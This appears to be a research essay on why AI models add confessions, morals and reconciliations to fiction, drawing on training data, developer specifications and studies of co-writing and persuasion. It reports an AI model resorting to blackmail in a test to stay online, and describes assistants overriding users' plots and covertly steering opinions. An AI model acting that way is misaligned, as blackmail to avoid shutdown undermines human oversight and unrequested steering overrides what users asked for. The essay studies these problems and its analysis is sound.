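
*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* suggests that a small amount of training text may be enough to set a default. Of its 20,000 machine-written stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "Mara", "lighthouse" and "clockmaker". "Elias" appeared about 900 times as often in these stories as in a sample of contemporary novels.

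The researchers then searched Olmo 3's training data and found few of these words in the pretraining text. The post-training data contained 78,958 stories, and fewer than 4% of them used any of the 11 words. The share rose with each stage:

| Stage | Stories in the training data | Share with any of the 11 words |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68,674 | 3.0% |
| DPO | 6,876 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 10.9% |

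Most of the SFT stories came from real conversations with ChatGPT, including fan fiction, crude jokes and adult material. The finished models write very little of this when someone simply asks for a story. The researchers speculate, but did not test, that training teaches models to avoid sexual content and copyrighted characters, which leaves the lighthouse keeper as a safe choice. If they are right, edifying endings might survive for the same reason, since a story in which two sisters make up is unlikely to offend anyone.

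The researchers searched only the chosen answers in the DPO pairs, not the rejected ones. If the rejected answers mention lighthouses just as often, the model can't have learned to favor lighthouses from the preference data. The other three companies' data are private, so outsiders can't repeat the search on them.

Edifying endings would also be harder to trace to a source in training than lighthouses or the name "Elara". That name hardly ever occurs in published fiction, so its appearance in a story suggests a narrow source. Lessons and reconciliations are common throughout human writing, so a model could have learned them from almost any of its training text.

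### Safety training and stories about good machines

Developers train assistants to be considerate and avoid harm, and the same network that answers users' questions also writes their stories. A habit of forgiveness learned in conversation might carry over into fiction. Models' trouble portraying egoists and villains fits this account, but doesn't show which training caused that trouble.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, ran the closest controlled experiment, though not on fiction. They used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, such as one that favours personal choice and one that favours the group. They trained copies of three models toward one side and tested them throughout training. Under SFT, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, including ones about work and family, topics left out of the training. They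 also favoured that side when they answered in their own words, although the training had used only multiple-choice questions.

The models also became harder to steer as training went on, following explicit instructions to answer from the opposite side less and less reliably. Outright refusal explained only a small part of this. In most failures, the model could no longer identify which answer matched the side it had been told to take. Dierking and colleagues restored much of the lost ability by training the models only to recognize the two sides, which left the default mostly unchanged.

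For fiction, this suggests that one cause could produce both defaults and overrides. A model trained heavily toward forgiveness would have the bookkeeper confess when the request leaves the ending open. With more training, it might also lose the ability to recognize an unrepentant ending, and write a confession even when the user has ruled one out. However, real post-training mixes many goals, and the researchers say their setup does not describe the models people use. Choosing between two answers is also very different from plotting a story.

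Some developers now put morally instructive stories directly into the training data. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), Anthropic's Opus 4 model resorted to blackmail in a test to stay online. The company attributed this mainly to internet text, including science fiction, in which AI is evil and wants to preserve itself. As a remedy, it suggested further training on synthetic stories in which an AI behaves ethically.

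Training a model on many stories in which the main character does the right thing might lead it to write more of them. But the training stories are about how an AI behaves, so the effect might not extend to fiction about human characters, such as a bookkeeper who steals. No published test compares a model's fiction before and after such training.

The timing also rules out synthetic stories as the original cause. In 2023, three years before Anthropic's account, GPT-4 was already turning a horror film into a story about making amends and gaining wisdom. Recent models from four other developers share the tendency. At most, synthetic stories could strengthen a tendency that Claude models already had.

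### Explanations that don't involve values

Models might write edifying endings simply because they are easy to write. Acceptance requires no new event, contradicts nothing earlier in the story, and suits a theft, a death or a divorce equally well. A model can have the bookkeeper make her peace even if it has lost track of who holds the key to the bakery office. Letting her get away with the theft is harder, because the story has to be consistent about what her brother knows and explain why he never checks the accounts.

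Weak plotting doesn't seem to be the main cause of edifying endings. If it were, they should become rarer as models improve, but the five models that Russell and colleagues tested, all far more capable than the GPT-4 of 2023, still resolved their stories through acceptance much more often than human writers did. Base models should also have the problem at least as badly as assistants, but in the single example from Li and colleagues, the base model kept a debate tense and the trained version resolved it with a moral.

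A better test would give the model a detailed plan that includes the final event. If the lesson disappears, the model was adding it because it had difficulty plotting an ending. If the model follows the plan and still has the narrator explain the consequences of stealing money, difficulty with plotting can't be the whole explanation.

Models may also have learned the tendency from human stories. The most common arc in the human film plots that Tian and colleagues studied was a fall followed by a recovery, and the narrator comments on the theme in about half of the published stories in StoryScope. A model trained only on human fiction would therefore write many edifying endings.

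Human habits can't explain why models write more of these endings than people do, but models could have learned the endings from human writing. Fiction contains many familiar reconciliations, and a preference for familiar text would make them dominant. If so, a developer who removed every moral instruction from the training might still get the same endings.

### Which links researchers have shown

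The most plausible account is that models learn stock endings from human fiction, raters or fine-tuning data slightly favour those endings, and training turns that preference into a habit. The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others.

| Link | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Post-training changes the emotional texture of stories | Shown for Olmo by stage, and for three other families from start to finish |
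| Post-training makes edifying endings more common | Inferred, since no study has counted endings at each stage |
| Raters favour familiar text | Shown for general requests, inferred for stories |
| Raters favour edifying endings over equally good ones | Inferred |
| Rewarding happy text makes fiction happier | Shown in 2019 for very short passages |
| One-sided training takes over the default and weakens instructions | Shown for everyday dilemmas, inferred for fiction |
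| Training on stories about ethical AI changes the fiction users get | Untested |

Olmo's public data would let someone test the two links about edifying endings. They could generate stories with each version of the model, giving all the trained versions the same instruction, and count how many stories have edifying endings. They could then read the chosen and rejected stories in the preference data to see whether the chosen ones are more edifying.

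The second step might need a lot of reading. If raters pick the edifying ending 62% of the time, about 130 pairs with different endings would give the usual 80% chance of detecting the preference. If they pick it only 52.5% of the time, the test needs about 3,100 such pairs. Olmo's preference data contain 6,876 chosen stories, but many of them are probably paired with a story that has the same kind of ending. A preference strong enough to remove most sad endings from a model's output could therefore be too small to detect in the data that caused it.

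## What developers tell their models to do with fiction

Developers might want uplifting stories and deliberately train their models to write edifying endings. Some developers publish the rules they train their models to follow, so outsiders can check. These include OpenAI's *Model Spec* and Anthropic's *constitution* for Claude.

A rule may apply to the events of a story or only to what the assistant says to the user. An assistant can obey a rule against lecturing users and still write stories in which every thief repents.

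### OpenAI's rules on creative work

The current Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it now has five central values. The model should be faithful to what people intend, keep harm to a minimum, be honest and transparent, respect people's agency, and act with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company also retired much of its detailed style guidance.

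Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. The 27 October 2025 version is therefore still a useful guide to what OpenAI wants, although individual rules may have changed. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe updates in December 2025 and August 2026, and neither summary mentions a change to the rules on creative work.

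In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told the model to help with role-play and creative work "without attempting to impose an objective point of view", as an exception to its general rule to give balanced information on moral questions. The narrator of the bakery story can therefore take the bookkeeper's side throughout, without a paragraph on how the apprentice feels.

A separate rule, "Be creative", is more relevant to default endings. It calls for some risk-taking, "not always going for the safest or most predictable option". But its examples are a podcast name and a tweet about discounted baked goods, so a model trained on them would learn little about how to end a story.

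Plots have the clearest protection when the user has already written them. When translating or otherwise transforming a text, the model should change only what the user asks it to. A translation of the bakery story, for example, should keep the bookkeeper unrepentant. In a chat, the model may suggest other changes, but it shouldn't make them without being asked.

OpenAI also disapproves of unrequested moral comment. In one example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and a reply that begins with ethical questions counts as a violation. The example concerns comments to the user about the request, so a story could contain the same moral without breaking the rule.

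The table applies four of these rules to the bakery story.

| Rule in the October 2025 text | Remark to the user about theft | Confession the user ruled out | Confession where the ending was open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the user's instructions | Allowed, unless the user asked for the story alone | Breaks the rule | Allowed |
| Don't moralize about a request | Breaks the rule | Not covered | Not covered |
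| Don't change supplied text unasked | Allowed as a suggestion | Breaks the rule if the user supplied the ending | Not covered |
| Don't always choose the safest option | Not covered | Not covered | Discouraged if it is the stock ending |

OpenAI therefore prohibits the override clearly, through the ordinary duty to follow instructions. It has much less to say about the default.

The October 2026 version adds a passage on paternalism. As Mowshowitz quotes it, a model that privately decides what someone really wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". The model may point out something the user might regret, such as an angry email, but the user decides. Applied to fiction, this would let an assistant ask whether the bookkeeper should face any consequences, but not add them because the user might appreciate them later.

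OpenAI gave a broader reason for this restraint in a March 2026 explanation of its approach. The company aims to benefit humanity, but it does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own. If models chose which instructions to obey according to the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". A model that reformed fictional criminals for the reader's benefit would be doing something of this kind.

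### Rules that might encourage edifying defaults

However, in the October 2025 text, OpenAI also tells the model to assume that the user leans slightly toward kindness, truth-seeking, personal growth and the good of humanity when a request is ambiguous and nothing suggests otherwise. OpenAI adds that this assumption must never override an explicit or implied instruction, so it can't justify a confession that the user ruled out.

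But it could affect an ending that the user left open. A model trained to assume that people prefer kindness might well have the brother forgive his sister. The passage doesn't mention stories, and nobody has shown that it affects them, but it is the closest thing in the document to a basis for edifying endings by default.

The same version had a section called "Love humanity", in which OpenAI asked the model to show values in line with the company's mission. Its examples were about conversation, such as whether to be nice to a friend. OpenAI dropped this section from the October 2026 version, along with one on curiosity and a reference to kindness. Mowshowitz considers this a mistake because he doesn't regard loving humanity as a matter of style.

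The new version could have the same influence through its value of care. In Newsroom America's summary, that value includes considering the people the model's work affects, respecting social and professional norms, and producing dependable work. If training applied those norms to characters as well as users, a bookkeeper who steals from her brother might again have to apologize. OpenAI presumably doesn't intend this, because good fiction is full of people who break social norms.

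### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic relies more on character than OpenAI does. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution, and thinks the October 2026 update widened the difference. *SpecEval*, a 2025 study of whether models follow their developers' own specifications, reports that Anthropic trains Claude to have traits such as "curiosity, open-mindedness, and thoughtfulness".

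The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 also rejects moralizing, listing unrequested lectures and refusals to engage with fiction among the familiar failures of excessive caution. Like OpenAI's tobacco example, this covers remarks and refusals, but not a story in which Claude has the bookkeeper confess at dawn.

When a developer emphasizes character in training, it is harder to tell whether a tendency in the model's fiction is policy or a side effect. A developer that trains a model to be thoughtful and considerate may not want it to write thoughtful, considerate thieves. OpenAI's approach has a similar problem wherever its rules describe values, but testers can at least check whether a model obeys an explicit instruction to follow the user's plot.

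### Where developers want the model to intervene

Some changes to stories are deliberate. In the October 2025 text, OpenAI sets several limits that apply to fiction or could affect it:

- **Sexual content involving minors.** The model must refuse, whether the content is fictional or real. No user, business or system message can lift this rule.
- **Usable instructions for harm.** A character can make methamphetamine, but the story can't include the exact quantities, temperatures and times. Calling the recipe historical or informational doesn't help, and a fictional frame wouldn't either.
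- **Hatred and violent extremism.** The model must not demean protected groups or praise violent extremists. It may depict hateful content in critical, analytical or educational contexts.
- **Explicit sex and extreme gore.** These are acceptable in artistic, historical and similar contexts where they are appropriate. When a user asks for a "steamy" story about sex on a train, the model should write one without explicit detail.
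- **Signs that the user is at risk.** The model should respond to the person with support and, where appropriate, crisis resources.

Most of these limits affect a story's details, not its outcome. The methamphetamine cook can get rich and die happy in old age, as long as readers can't follow his recipe. Likewise, a model can tone down the gore in a murder scene without making the murderer regret the killing.

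The rule on hateful content is less clear. Fiction isn't on its list of acceptable contexts, so a model might have someone rebuke a bigoted character to make him acceptable under the rule. That edifying change would have a basis in policy, but the rule can't explain why a character confesses to ordinary theft, as in the bakery story.

OpenAI's example refusal about minors also includes an offer of an edifying story. When a user asks for a story about a student having sex with a teacher, the model declines and offers to write one about the psychological, ethical and legal consequences. The model proposes this openly, though, and the user can turn it down.

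Asking for a dark story isn't itself a sign of risk. But if a user asks for a story about a suicide and also writes that everyone would be better off without them, that remark calls for a direct response, and a hopeful ending to the story would be a poor substitute. OpenAI cites a reply about the many great things to live for as an example of what not to write to someone who may be suicidal.

The limits are stricter for teenagers. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17, and the release notes say the model should refuse to take part in sexualized or violent immersive role-play with them. A model that makes a cruel villain leave the scene when a teenager is playing may therefore be following the rules. A tester should record the account's age setting before counting such a case as a failure.

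In September 2025, OpenAI also replaced its earlier refusal style for requests near a safety boundary with *safe completion*, in which the model provides as much as it safely can. For fiction, this may turn some refusals into sanitized stories. In the train story, for example, the model first tells the user that it can't write explicit sex, then writes a sanitized version. Softening a story without telling the user is harder to defend, particularly when no safety rule applies.

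### How a business can change the default

Many people use these models through another company's product. OpenAI ranks the instructions in a *chain of command*. Its fixed root rules come first, followed by system rules, which only OpenAI can change. Instructions from the business that built the product come next, then the user's instructions, and finally *guidelines*, weak defaults that context alone can override.

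Suppose the company behind a children's reading app tells the model to end every story with the main character putting things right. A user then asks for a story in which a dishonest bookkeeper escapes. The company's instructions take priority over the user's, so the model should follow them. If the bookkeeper confesses, that ending comes from the company's policy rather than the model's choice.

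However, the model should usually disclose the conflict. In one of OpenAI's examples, a business allows only metric units and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles. The model should explain that it can't answer in miles and then give the distance in kilometres. By the same reasoning, the reading app's model should explain that it can't leave the theft unresolved, unless the business has marked its instruction as confidential. If the model added the confession without explanation, the user would think it had misunderstood.

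A business can also loosen the default. The maker of a horror game could tell the model that the game's villains never relent or apologize, and that instruction would override any general preference for kindness. The maker could not allow sexual content involving minors or working instructions for a bomb. In the October 2025 version, it couldn't override the rule on erotica and gore either, although OpenAI was exploring how to allow them in age-appropriate settings.

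Users can change guidelines implicitly. In OpenAI's example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly permitted swearing. Similarly, someone who pastes in three chapters of bleak crime fiction and asks for the fourth has implied that the detective shouldn't find peace in it.

The October 2026 version adds a subsection on context, including earlier conversations and stored memories. By Mowshowitz's account, the model should adjust to a user's history but not overgeneralize from it or let it override the details of a request. For example, a user who enjoyed a cosy mystery last week should still get a story about an unrepentant thief if they ask for one today.

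A test of story endings in ChatGPT measures the model together with OpenAI's current system messages. In January 2026, for example, the company used a system message to make GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality more conversational. Sending the same requests through the API, without any business instructions, reveals the model's own default more clearly. Comparing the two would show whether ChatGPT's instructions make endings softer.

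### Comparing the rules with what models write

By February 2025, OpenAI was already telling its models to avoid steering users. Russell and colleagues later found that the narrators in stories by GPT-5.4, which reached ChatGPT in March 2026, tended to explain the theme, as did those of the other four models. Claude's stories showed the same general tendency, although Anthropic objects to unrequested moralizing.

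The tendency is more likely a side effect of training, especially in the case of overrides. OpenAI gains nothing from telling models to follow a user's instructions while secretly wanting them to change the plot. It also acknowledges in the October 2025 text that its released models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi lean the same way, though OpenAI's document doesn't govern them. A common cause in training data or ratings would explain this more easily than five separate policies.

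The argument is weaker when the user hasn't specified an ending. Neither company's objection to lecturing prohibits a hopeful one, and OpenAI's assumption about kindness might encourage it. A model that has its narrator explain the theme of an open-ended story may be writing badly without breaking any rule. Describing both the rules and the behaviour with the word "moralizing" therefore makes the gap between them look larger than it is.

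Formal tests of compliance could miss the problem for the same reason. In March 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) announced a set of tests for how well models follow OpenAI's document. A test based on the tobacco example would detect a lecture about theft but pass a story in which the thief repents. A test can detect the override only if it includes requests that rule out repentance and checks whether the plot follows them.

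The most direct evidence against the side-effect explanation would be private instructions to raters to reward hope, remorse or a lesson in ordinary fiction. OpenAI says the public Model Spec may not include every detail but is fully consistent with the behaviour the company intends. Such instructions would contradict that claim of consistency if they covered stories where the user had ruled out repentance.

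If models made edifying changes mostly on subjects that the safety rules cover, softening stories about extremists but not those about dishonest bookkeepers, that would also suggest they were applying a policy too broadly. The small co-writing study by Li and colleagues found the reverse with Gemini, which moralized more often on harmless topics. But the study covered only 24 sessions with another company's model, so it can't settle the question.

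The October 2026 revision, which removed "Love humanity" and the reference to kindness, allows another test. A tester could send the same open-ended story requests to OpenAI models trained before and after the change. If the later models' stories are less edifying, the earlier wording probably contributed to the habit. Other parts of the training will have changed too, so the best evidence would come from OpenAI training two copies of one model, one with those passages and one without.

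## Effects on writers, readers and the range of stories

An assistant that adds lessons to stories could change what a writer says, make different people's stories more alike, or influence what readers believe. Researchers have tested all three possibilities, but few looked at how stories end, so their results provide only indirect evidence about edifying endings.

### When an assistant changes the writer's meaning

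The best evidence on how AI assistance affects the meaning of people's writing comes from essays, not stories. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness. They gave 55 randomly chosen participants access to GPT-4o-mini; 27 relied on it heavily, and 28 used it to generate little or none of their text. The share of essays that stayed neutral was 68.9% higher among the heavy users than among the 45 people without access.

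That increase is relative. If 30% of the unaided essays had been neutral, for example, the heavy users' figure would be about 51%. The heavy users also chose to rely on the model, and people without a firm view on money may have been more willing to let it write for them. Comparing all 55 people with the other 45 would avoid this problem.

Heavy users felt their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied as the people who wrote alone. A developer who asks users only whether they are satisfied could miss the change.

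The second part of the study is closer to what happens when someone pastes in a finished story. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 essays that students wrote about self-driving cars in 2021 and had three models revise them using an expert's feedback. The students' own revisions had been small and went in various directions. The models made larger changes and pushed the essays in the same direction, toward support for the cars.

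Conclusions changed even when the instruction was to correct the grammar. One student had argued that America was perhaps not ready, since the perks "do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku's grammar edit changed this to say that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, which reverses the student's reason. This evidence comes from reading examples, so it doesn't show how often grammar edits change conclusions.

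*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* by Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) reports that AI help made writers seem more opinionated and more positive. In the study, 2,939 people wrote paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI, and 11,091 readers gave their impressions of the writers. Writers objected to many such distortions but preferred the assisted text even when they knew about them. When the researchers trained reward models to reduce the distortions, users accepted the text less often. If people treat fiction the same way, some who dislike unrequested confessions in principle may still pick the version that has one.

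Nobody seems to have run the grammar test on stories. A tester could take stories written by people in which the wrongdoers never repent, ask an AI assistant to correct only the spelling and punctuation, and count how many endings change.

### What professional writers report

*Fabula* cites complaints about moralistic endings from a 2024 co-writing study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, which used models that are now several generations old. *Fabula* also describes a 2025 experiment in which newer models, fine-tuned on particular authors' work, imitated those authors' styles well enough to succeed in blind tests with trained judges. That is progress on prose, but a story can match an author's style and still end with a lesson the author would have cut.

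A Google DeepMind team developed the Fabula app through interviews and writing sessions with 42 experts. Before the app writes any script, it makes a plan of what happens in each scene, what the audience learns and how they feel. Writers can edit the plan at every level, so they could delete a planned confession before it becomes a scene.

The plan might also encourage stories with lessons. Its more elaborate versions give each story an "existential question", such as whether success matters more than authenticity, and each character's actions are supposed to imply an answer. A writer may find it harder to leave a thieving bookkeeper unrepentant if the theft has to imply an answer to a question about loyalty. The effect on endings is untested, but some writers objected to the idea that one set of story structures suits every storytelling tradition.

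Professional writers' testimony shows which faults bother them but not how common those faults are, because writers are likely to remember the worst endings.

### Better single stories, less variety between them

Post-training narrows what a model writes, and people who use the same model may pass that narrowness on. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had 293 people write eight-sentence stories for teenagers and young adults. Some worked alone, some could request one three-sentence idea from GPT-4, and some could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories.

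When writers had up to five ideas available, their stories were rated 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness, which covered suitability for the audience and the prospect of becoming a book. The less inventive writers gained the most.

The assisted stories were also more alike. Doshi and Hauser turned each story into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and scored its similarity to the average of the others in its group from 0 to 100. Access to one idea raised the similarity by 0.87 points. A later paper, *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (Wan and Kalman, 2025), describes this as a rise of 10.7%, but that is the increase as a share of the 8.1-point range among unaided stories, and it makes a real effect sound larger than it is.

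Doshi and Hauser compare the situation to a social dilemma, because each writer gains from AI help while readers as a group get a narrower range of stories. Their experiment provides little evidence about endings, because GPT-4 supplied only a starting idea and people wrote the stories.

*Echoes in AI* (2025) gives an example about endings. GPT-4 wrote several continuations of the first part of a Kafka short story. They were conventional and much alike, while Kafka's ending is unusual, though few human writers would compare well with Kafka either.

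Later work mostly supports the finding that AI reduces variety. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) pooled six experiments from only four studies, with 1,017 participants, and found that work produced with AI was less diverse by 0.86 standard deviations (95% interval 0.40 to 1.33).

Wan and Kalman argue that the loss of variety comes from giving everyone ideas from the same prompt. They had GPT-4o write plots as ten invented personas, such as a comedy-loving technophile from the Caribbean. Plots by different personas had an average similarity of 82.9, compared with 91.0 for plots that GPT-4 wrote from Doshi and Hauser's single prompt. When 97 people then wrote stories with or without these plots, the assisted stories were not significantly more alike. An experiment this small could have missed a modest loss, and ordinary chatbot users aren't given such personas.

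### How much of the model's story survives editing

People rarely keep a first draft unchanged. For *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) asked 200 people to write stories of 250 to 350 words, half of them using GPT-5-mini. Of those using the model, 91% asked it for at least one complete draft. Across this task and a second one, writing product pitches, the first drafts were 43% more similar to each other, as measured by embeddings, than the texts people submitted.

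After editing, the assisted stories were about as varied in wording as the unaided ones, but they were still more alike on most embedding measures. Jo and Raghavan infer that people changed the phrasing while the deeper narrative structure and style stayed more uniform. A confession that the model put in the first draft might therefore remain in the story even after a writer thoroughly reworded it.

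Participants who reused little of the model's text wrote stories about as varied as those of people working alone, even though they had consulted the model several times. They chose how much to reuse, so reusing less text may not have caused the variety. Experience with AI didn't help, and more experienced users tended to reuse more text.

Which part of the work a person does also matters. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) organized a relay in which one contributor planned a story, the next drafted it, and others reviewed and revised it twice. Stories made entirely by GPT-4 Turbo scored 5.10 out of 7 for creativity, against 4.35 for stories made entirely by people. But the AI stories were less varied, with a diversity score of 0.19 against 0.53 for the human stories, where 0 would mean that all the stories had the same meaning. Given the same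 prompt, two separate AI relays produced stories about a researcher who treats a conscious machine as compensation for the loss of his daughter.

When one person joined an otherwise automated relay, they helped most as the planner. The stories kept their high ratings, and the added variety lasted through the later AI stages. A person who revised the drafts also added variety, but the ratings fell. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2024) is consistent with this, as it found no significant rise in the similarity of story genres when people still took part in ideas and outlines. Genre is a coarse measure, though, because a family drama in which the brother forgives his sister would count the same as one in which he never learns what she did.

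None of these experiments counted confessions, lessons or reconciliations. In StoryScope, 27% of human stories and 47% of machine stories ended in acceptance. If assistants wrote a quarter of the stories people read, roughly 32% of all the stories they read would end that way (0.75 × 27 + 0.25 × 47). Few readers would notice a rise from 27% to 32%, but someone who read only machine stories would see such an ending almost half the time.

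### Opinions that arrive as suggestions

Writing with a biased assistant can change what people say they believe. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had instructed to argue for one side. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that people with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with it, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held the same opinion.

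The researchers deliberately gave GPT-3 a strong bias. When a participant argued firmly for the other side, GPT-3's suggestions tended to follow the participant, so the researchers inserted a hidden reminder of its assigned position before the latest sentence. A model that leans only mildly toward forgiveness might stop doing so once the writer has made the bookkeeper's indifference clear.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a larger successor to the earlier study, also found that attitudes moved toward the assistant's position, in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included standardized testing, the death penalty and voting by felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Warning people about the bias did not prevent the shift, and suggestions had a stronger effect than ready-made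 arguments, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*. One explanation is that people come to believe what they have written.

Writers may not notice this. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat (2026) interviewed 19 people and analysed 1,291 co-writing sessions. Judging the assistant's suggestions took up effort that would otherwise have gone into finding ideas and words. The writers still felt in full control, because they could always edit the text.

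### Eight weeks of covert argument

Ordinary use gives an assistant fewer chances to persuade. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it. After four normal weeks, the chatbot began arguing against some participants' views on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Others used an unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation.

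| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| 95% interval for the shift in support | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |
| Typical length of the argument, in words | 54 per conversation | 212 |

The 1-point shift is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although the finer attitude scale did detect a small effect.

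The chatbot making the covert argument raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants assigned to it never saw the topic, even after the researchers added economic news and conversation starters. This rarity doesn't fully explain the small effect. For people who received the argument because of their assignment, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect.

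Timing probably accounts for some of the difference. Participants gave their views immediately after the open conversation, but many had last seen the covert argument days or weeks earlier. Among those whose conversations had offered an opening in the final 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099. Velez and colleagues ran this analysis after seeing the data, and it compares people by what they did during the experiment, so it is only suggestive.

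### Why these results don't settle the effect of stories

If an edifying story changes a reader's beliefs, they are more likely to be beliefs about how often people own up to a wrong, or whether an injured brother ought to forgive, than about a policy. Neither the co-writing experiments nor the covert chatbot experiment measured beliefs like these. The covert chatbot also argued against each person's existing view, whereas most readers probably approve of remorse already, so even a large number of stories about repentance might not change their views.

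Exposure to stories could be much heavier, though. The chatbot's opportunities were limited to conversations about money or work, but anyone who finishes a story they requested reads its ending. Someone who generates and finishes a story every evening for eight weeks reads 56 endings. The covert result therefore can't rule out an effect from fiction.

Co-writing a story is probably closer to the experiments by Jakesch and colleagues, since the user may accept a suggested apology and build the next scene on it. But a novelist who writes about a repentant thief isn't stating a personal opinion, so the link between writing something and believing it may be weaker.

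A direct test would recruit people who already generate fiction and randomly give them one of two assistants for several weeks. One would keep its usual endings, and the other would vary them. Afterwards, participants could predict what wrongdoers will do in new situations and write a short story of their own without help. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

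where d is the effect in standard deviations, with the usual 5% significance and 80% power. An effect of 0.36 would need about 121 people per group. One of 0.034 would need about 13,600, although measuring the same beliefs beforehand could reduce that considerably. A small study that found nothing would therefore leave open an effect as small as the covert chatbot's.

### Who gets the default ending

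Gupta and colleagues analysed ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 and found that 2% of the users who asked for fiction accounted for more than 80% of the fiction conversations. About half of these conversations involved fan fiction, and more than a quarter were sexually explicit.

Many requests were detailed, and the median first message was 103 words long. One user wanted two heroes from the video game *Persona 4* to reveal themselves as evil, and listed traits such as sadistic, manipulative and power-hungry. GPT-4 wrote the scene, with one of the pair "smiling wickedly". So even an older model could write villains when a user specified what they wanted.

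Heavy users also restarted or revised the same stories many times. The most prolific user began nearly the same story thousands of times, about a schoolgirl who goes into labour in a clubroom. In one GPT-3.5 version, paramedics arrive and the baby is born healthy. The user often reused the same prompt before eventually adding part of a reply to it, which suggests they had found a version worth continuing. Another user revised a time-travel story in more than 30 conversations, adding a magical scarf, a murderer's identity and eventually a son.

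Trying again helps only if the model sometimes writes the ending the user wants. If attempts are independent and each has the same chance p of producing that ending, the chance of getting it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Chance per story | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 30 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 89% | over 99% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% | 79% |
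| 0.29% | 0.29% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 8.3% |

The last row uses the share of sad endings from the earlier illustration of a weakly restrained reward. With odds like that, a user would gain little by repeating the prompt and would have to change it.

Someone who asks for one story, in one sentence, sees only the first ending the assistant writes. Occasional users therefore probably receive the default ending most often, but this is an inference. Gupta and colleagues did not compare endings between heavy and occasional users, and they could not tell whether people repeated a request because they were dissatisfied or because they enjoyed seeing the story come out differently.

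The imbalance also affects how a developer should measure the problem. Suppose 2% of users produce 80% of the stories and always get the endings they want, while everyone else gets an unwanted lesson half the time. The failure rate is then 10% across all stories but 49% when averaged over users.

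## Judging when steering imposes values

An unrequested lesson might be only a nuisance, like a character with the wrong name, or it might be *value imposition*, which means putting one party's values into another's work or choices without consent. The experiments on readers' beliefs can't settle which it is, because a writer can end up with someone else's moral in their story even if their own opinions never change.

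### Six questions to ask about a story

Someone who has both the request and the finished story can judge a case by answering six questions.

1. What did the user ask for? A clear instruction about the ending outweighs any guess about what the user would like.
2. What does the genre or setting imply? A fable or a bedtime story implies an edifying ending, but a crime story for adults doesn't. In their co-writing study, Li and colleagues call a moderated tone desirable in educational tools and stifling in adult fiction.
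3. Who could the story harm if the assistant wrote it as asked?
4. Did the assistant tell the user about the change?
5. How easily can the user undo it?
6. Is the added value widely shared or contested? Few people would defend letting an apprentice take the blame for a theft, but many would disagree about whether a man ought to forgive the thief because she is his sister.

If the user asked for the ending or the genre implies it, the assistant hasn't steered the story, and the remaining questions don't apply. A risk of harm can justify a change, but only one that reduces the harm. If the user had named the bookkeeper after a real neighbour, for example, presenting her as a thief could damage her reputation, and a confession would make that worse. Changing the name would solve the problem without altering the ending.

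When preventing harm doesn't justify the change, the user can consent to it only if the assistant discloses it. An assistant that says it added a confession and offers to remove it has still failed to follow the instruction, but the user can decide whether to keep the confession. The seriousness of the imposition then depends on how hard the change is to undo and how much people disagree about the value it promotes.

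The bakery story names no real people and teaches no dangerous technique, so it puts nobody at risk. The table shows how the other questions apply to the five results.

| Result | Did the user want it? | Did the assistant disclose it? | Work needed to undo it | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She escapes and passes the bread | Yes | No change to disclose | None | No steering |
| She confesses at dawn | No, the user ruled it out | No | Rewrite the last 150 words | Imposition |
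| The narrator remarks on the cost of stolen money | The user neither asked for it nor ruled it out | No | Delete a sentence | Slight imposition |
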